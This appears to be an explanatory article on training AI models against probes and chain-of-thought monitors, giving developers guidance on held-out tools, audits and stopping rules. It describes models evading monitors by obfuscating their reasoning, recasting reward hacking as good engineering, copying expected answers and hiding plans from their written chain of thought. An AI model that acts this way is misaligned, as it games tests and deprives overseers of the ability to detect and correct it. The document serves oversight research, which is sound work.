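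A model's reasoning may become less informative even if the company keeps graders away from it. Redwood Research describes two ways this can happen. Rewards for the final answer can change how a model reasons, and a model trained on an earlier model's outputs can inherit its tendency to leave things out.

Developers therefore need to measure monitorability as well as protect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models didn't appear to make them meaningfully harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the tests can detect simple models trained to hide their reasoning. OpenAI has since released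 data and code for the tests and added results for several older models to those models' system cards. OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own reasoning, for instance by telling it to think only in lowercase letters. A model that can't follow such an instruction would presumably find it harder to hide a plan.

Even an untouched chain of thought may not reveal deception. Hubinger, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, warned that a sufficiently clever deceptive model can leave its deception out of what it writes.

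### How activations differ

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the answer, so a model's chain of thought and activations can both contain things that it would lose reward for putting in the answer. But a penalty affects them differently. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each update is proportional to

A × ∇log π(c, y)

where c is the chain of thought, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model writes them, and A is how far the reward exceeded the average. A monitor that dislikes c lowers A, and the update makes those words less likely. The words are all that the monitor reads, so training presses directly on the thing it monitors.

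Adding a probe's reading to the reward, by contrast, puts no direct pressure on the activations the probe reads. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*. They trained models to write short Python functions when the models could see the expected answer and earned the most reward by copying it. The models that evaded the probe did so through the text they wrote. Some presented copying as good engineering, some copied and then admitted it, and others buried the copying in irrelevant words. With a strong enough penalty and enough restraint on drift from the starting model, all four models became honest and still passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

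Activations can also change as a side effect of training. In the same experiments, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when the training didn't use a probe. The models had apparently come to treat copying as honest, and they endorsed it more often when asked. A new probe fitted to examples of copying still detected it perfectly. Adding a penalty didn't increase this drift. But Gupta and Jenner found that about 30% of their models' evasion remained when they fed identical text to the original and trained models, so a penalty can sometimes affect how a model represents the same words.

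A broken probe is also easier to replace than a broken chain-of-thought monitor. Researchers can fit new probes to other layers and data, but every chain-of-thought monitor reads the same text, so none can recover thinking that the model has stopped writing down. People can also read a chain of thought without any tool, and it has already proved useful. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* therefore argues that developers have less to lose by training on a probe than by training on the reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues' results support this, because all three kinds of evasion they found were fairly easy to spot by reading the chain of thought. But that check only works if the developer has not trained on the chain of thought.

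### Before the run

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to penalise a probe for forbidden file access while training its largest model. It should first ask whether it needs the probe, a step inferred from the experiments. The log already records every file the agent opens, so a penalty based on the log would avoid training against any interpretability tool. Using the log may not be enough, though. In Countdown, discarding every run that opened the forbidden file worked in only one of three repetitions. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* also cites work by ariaw and colleagues in which a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run. The probe penalty did better than one based on true labels with errors added to reduce their accuracy to 90%, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.

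If the probe seems worthwhile, the company should decide which tools to hold out before training starts. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training and keeping those that need more, such as activation oracles and agents that investigate a model, for the final test. Goodfire concedes that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. A second linear probe at the next layer is therefore a poor choice for the final test, especially after training with a gradient, which damaged probes across many layers in Fel and colleagues' experiments. A tool that needs more compute isn't necessarily good either, since activation oracles did poorly at detecting unspoken awareness of being tested.

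The held-out set for the coding agent might contain the chain of thought, a probe of a different type fitted on different data, and a full audit. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* recommends measuring how strongly such measures are correlated. A developer can do this in a small trial by training a smaller model against the first probe and checking how much the other tools deteriorate. Duan and colleagues similarly recommend comparing monitors on held-out deceptive behaviour before and after training, and cite one set of experiments that cost about $250 per run. A small trial can miss problems that appear only after more training or in a larger model, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient for going ahead with the frontier model.

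The company should also keep a copy of the model from before it was trained on the tool. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would require companies to run their evaluations on that older copy and release it alongside the new one. Auditing the old copy can show whether the model had a problem that the new one may be hiding, but it's better to audit both because an audit of the old copy can't show that the new model is safe.

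### During the run

Mowshowitz's point about indirect pressure is a good reason to keep a record for every tool, including those that never enter the reward. The form below is an inference, and the entries are invented:

| Tool | How the company has used it | Pressure so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe for forbidden files | In the reward, read in a frozen copy | 2 million outputs, penalty strength 0.2 |
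| Chain-of-thought monitor | Reading, but staff repaired two training tasks after alarms | Two rounds of changes |
| Held-out probe | Reading only, refitted at each checkpoint | None |
| Full audit | One model failed and the company retrained it | One failed attempt |
| Log of opened files on private test tasks | Reading only | None |

The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that someone has to check this record against what the training code does. Redwood Research suggests reading a random sample of 100 inputs to the reward function. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If one in 10,000 is faulty, the chance is about 1%, and the company would need to read about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance. To find rare errors, the company can instead alter only the chain of thought in many transcripts and see whether the reward changes,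 which Redwood also suggests. The same method should work for a held-out probe, where replacing the probe's readings with random numbers should not change any reward.

Whether to refit a probe depends on what it is used for. Nanda worries that refitting the probe used in training, say every 100 steps, trains the model to be hard to probe in general. A commenter replied that moving a concept to a new direction doesn't make a model likely to encode it in a form no probe can read. Nanda answered that each refit still adds pressure on the model to be less readable. The evidence is mixed, since frequent refitting produced a nonlinear code in a small artificial network but not in the language models that researchers checked.

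The company can avoid most of this problem by using the probe only in the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that refitting the reward probe made little difference to honesty. The company should refit the held-out probes at each checkpoint, because ordinary training can make old ones useless, but it should never put the refitted probes into the reward. This arrangement is an inference from Taufeeque and colleagues' results and Nanda's concern.

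At least one test must measure behaviour without reading activations or the chain of thought. For the agent, that test could use its log from private tasks. Redwood Research warns that training on tests, or on examples that resemble them, may teach a model to recognise tests. Different people should therefore write the private tasks, using a different method from the one used for the training tasks.

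### When to stop

The company should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain the bad ones away. No source gives a complete set. The rules below are inferences from the work named beside them:

| Result | What it suggests | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probe's reading falls much further than the behaviour does | Training is teaching evasion | Baker and colleagues |
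| A held-out tool finds the behaviour in outputs the trained probe passes | The probe has a blind spot that training may be exploiting | *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* |
| Held-out tools lose more accuracy on labelled transcripts than in a control run without the penalty | Training on the probe is damaging the other tools | Duan and colleagues |
| A check shows that a held-out tool has influenced the reward | The company no longer has the independent test it thought it had | Redwood Research |

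In an example of the first rule, the agent opens a forbidden file in 60 of 200 private tasks before training, and the probe flags 56 of those. After training, the agent opens the file in 50 tasks and the probe flags four. The number of flagged tasks has fallen by 93% but the behaviour by only 17%, so the company should stop. If the agent had opened the file in four tasks after training and the probe had flagged all four, the company could continue.

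After stopping, the company can return to a checkpoint from before the problem and change its method. But if it keeps making changes until the held-out tools stop detecting a problem, it is selecting for models that pass those tools' checks, and the tools will gradually lose their value as evidence. The company should record each attempt and base its final decision on a tool it didn't use to choose among them. If it has only one tool that can detect the behaviour, it should keep that tool out of training.
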